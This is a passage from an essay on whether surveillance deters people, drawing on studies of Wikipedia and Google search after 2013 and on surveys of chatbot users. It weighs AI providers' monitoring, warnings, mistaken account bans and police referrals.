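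The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Salzberg extended the data to November 2018 and found no long-term decline. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that Penney counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. This shift could produce a slow decline, but not a sudden one.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, covered Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries during 2013. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble. Searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10% after the disclosures. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms fell too.

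Penney (2018), in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, reports a fall of only 4% for the version of this study published in 2017. A fall of a few per cent is probably the safer estimate. Google publishes a relative index instead of counts, so nobody can say how many searches people gave up. Some people may have switched to another search engine, but at the end of 2013 the privacy-focused DuckDuckGo still had only 0.4% of Google's traffic.

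Surveys suggest much larger effects. In Penney's survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, 78% said that knowing about government surveillance would make them more careful about what they searched for. In an October 2013 survey of 520 American writers, 16% said they had avoided searches or websites on controversial subjects. But Penney acknowledges that what people say about privacy doesn't always match what they do online.

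### What people keep from chatbots

In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, a third of AI users said they told chatbots things they kept from other people, and only 25% of respondents knew that police could obtain chats with a subpoena. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in such findings. If most people really don't know that anyone might read their chats, monitoring will put off few harmless users, but it will also deter little misuse.

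Users who do think about monitoring are sometimes guarded. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), a study of Reddit posts, describes people who discussed their mental health in vague terms because the company's staff might read the conversation. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used Claude for nearly all such conversations because of its privacy protections. Another valued the chatbot because they could share honest thoughts without judgement or consequences. A provider's referral policy might make people hide such thoughts.

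Surveys also show that many people worry about privacy and that many discuss personal matters with chatbots. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive, yet many had discussed health or money with ChatGPT, and 13% had asked for legal guidance. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that a quarter of American adults used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and that people who used them for health were divided on whether they were comfortable sharing personal health information. In a survey by the chatbot company ChatOn, reported in BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources*, more than half of respondents said they avoided sharing sensitive personal details.

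None of these studies separates fear of being reported to the police from fear of hackers, employers or the use of chats to train models. Futurism reported public anger at the news that OpenAI might report users, but nobody seems to have measured whether people then asked ChatGPT fewer personal questions. OpenAI could check by comparing the share of chats about health or legal trouble before and after the news.

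Even a small effect could involve many people. If 10 million people a year wanted to ask a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or violence at home, and fear of monitoring put off 4% of them, as in the Google study, that would be 400,000 people, compared with about 800 police referrals a year at OpenAI's recent rate. Many of the 400,000 would ask a doctor or a friend instead and lose nothing, but some would ask nobody.

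A provider could put off fewer harmless users by sending warnings only to the people on its list. Suppose a warning stops 20% of dangerous users and puts off 1% of harmless ones. If it goes to all million accounts, it stops 20 dangerous people and puts off about 10,000 harmless ones. If it goes only to the 1,000 listed accounts, it stops 10 dangerous people and puts off about 10 harmless ones.

A personal warning probably frightens harmless people more than a general notice does. Matias, Mou and colleagues (2020) studied 9,818 Twitter accounts in *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?* and found that people posted less after a copyright takedown. If a fifth of the 950 harmless people on the list stopped asking questions, the warning would put off 190 people, far fewer than 10,000. A provider that tests such warnings should count lawful questions as well as violations.

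### Mistaken bans and police reports

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded. If 3% of all the bans were mistaken, about 20,000 accounts would have been banned by mistake. The true number could be lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. It could also be higher, because the company judges its own decisions and some people open another account instead of appealing.

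A harmless user flagged by mistake can lose far more than a chatbot account. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse material, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police examined his data and concluded he had committed no crime. He appealed, but Google refused to restore the account, so he lost years of email and photos as well as his phone number. Matching against known images would not have flagged a new family photo, but classifiers, which Anthropic and OpenAI also use, can make this kind of mistake.

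How often AI companies report harmless people over what they write is unclear. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. None of the companies disclosed which specific facts determine whether they report a user, or whether the user finds out afterwards, which they would have to do to contest the report.

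Cheon and colleagues describe a Florida woman who wrote to Claude in September 2026 that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. It is unclear whether she meant it, so her case can't be counted as a success or a mistake. Cheon and colleagues argue that a referral always requires a risk of serious harm and a judgement based on facts or good faith, and normally an identifiable target. They also argue that using the conversation later to punish someone needs a separate justification. By their standard, police might be right to visit a person who wrote a threat to a chatbot even if charging her for it would be wrong.

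Monitoring can also clear innocent people. GPS data from tagged offenders in England and Wales may have prevented about 16,000 arrests, and the data in the San Francisco father's account helped to clear him after Google's mistake. But GPS data clears people because police can compare their movements with the time and place of a known crime. After a referral over a threat, there is often no crime yet, and the chat log cannot prove that the user would never have acted.

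Chat records could still help someone police suspect of a past crime, for example by showing that another person was using the account. This requires the provider to keep the records, but not to scan them or report anyone. Google keeps API prompts for abuse monitoring for only 55 days, so a helpful record might be gone by the time a suspect asked for it.
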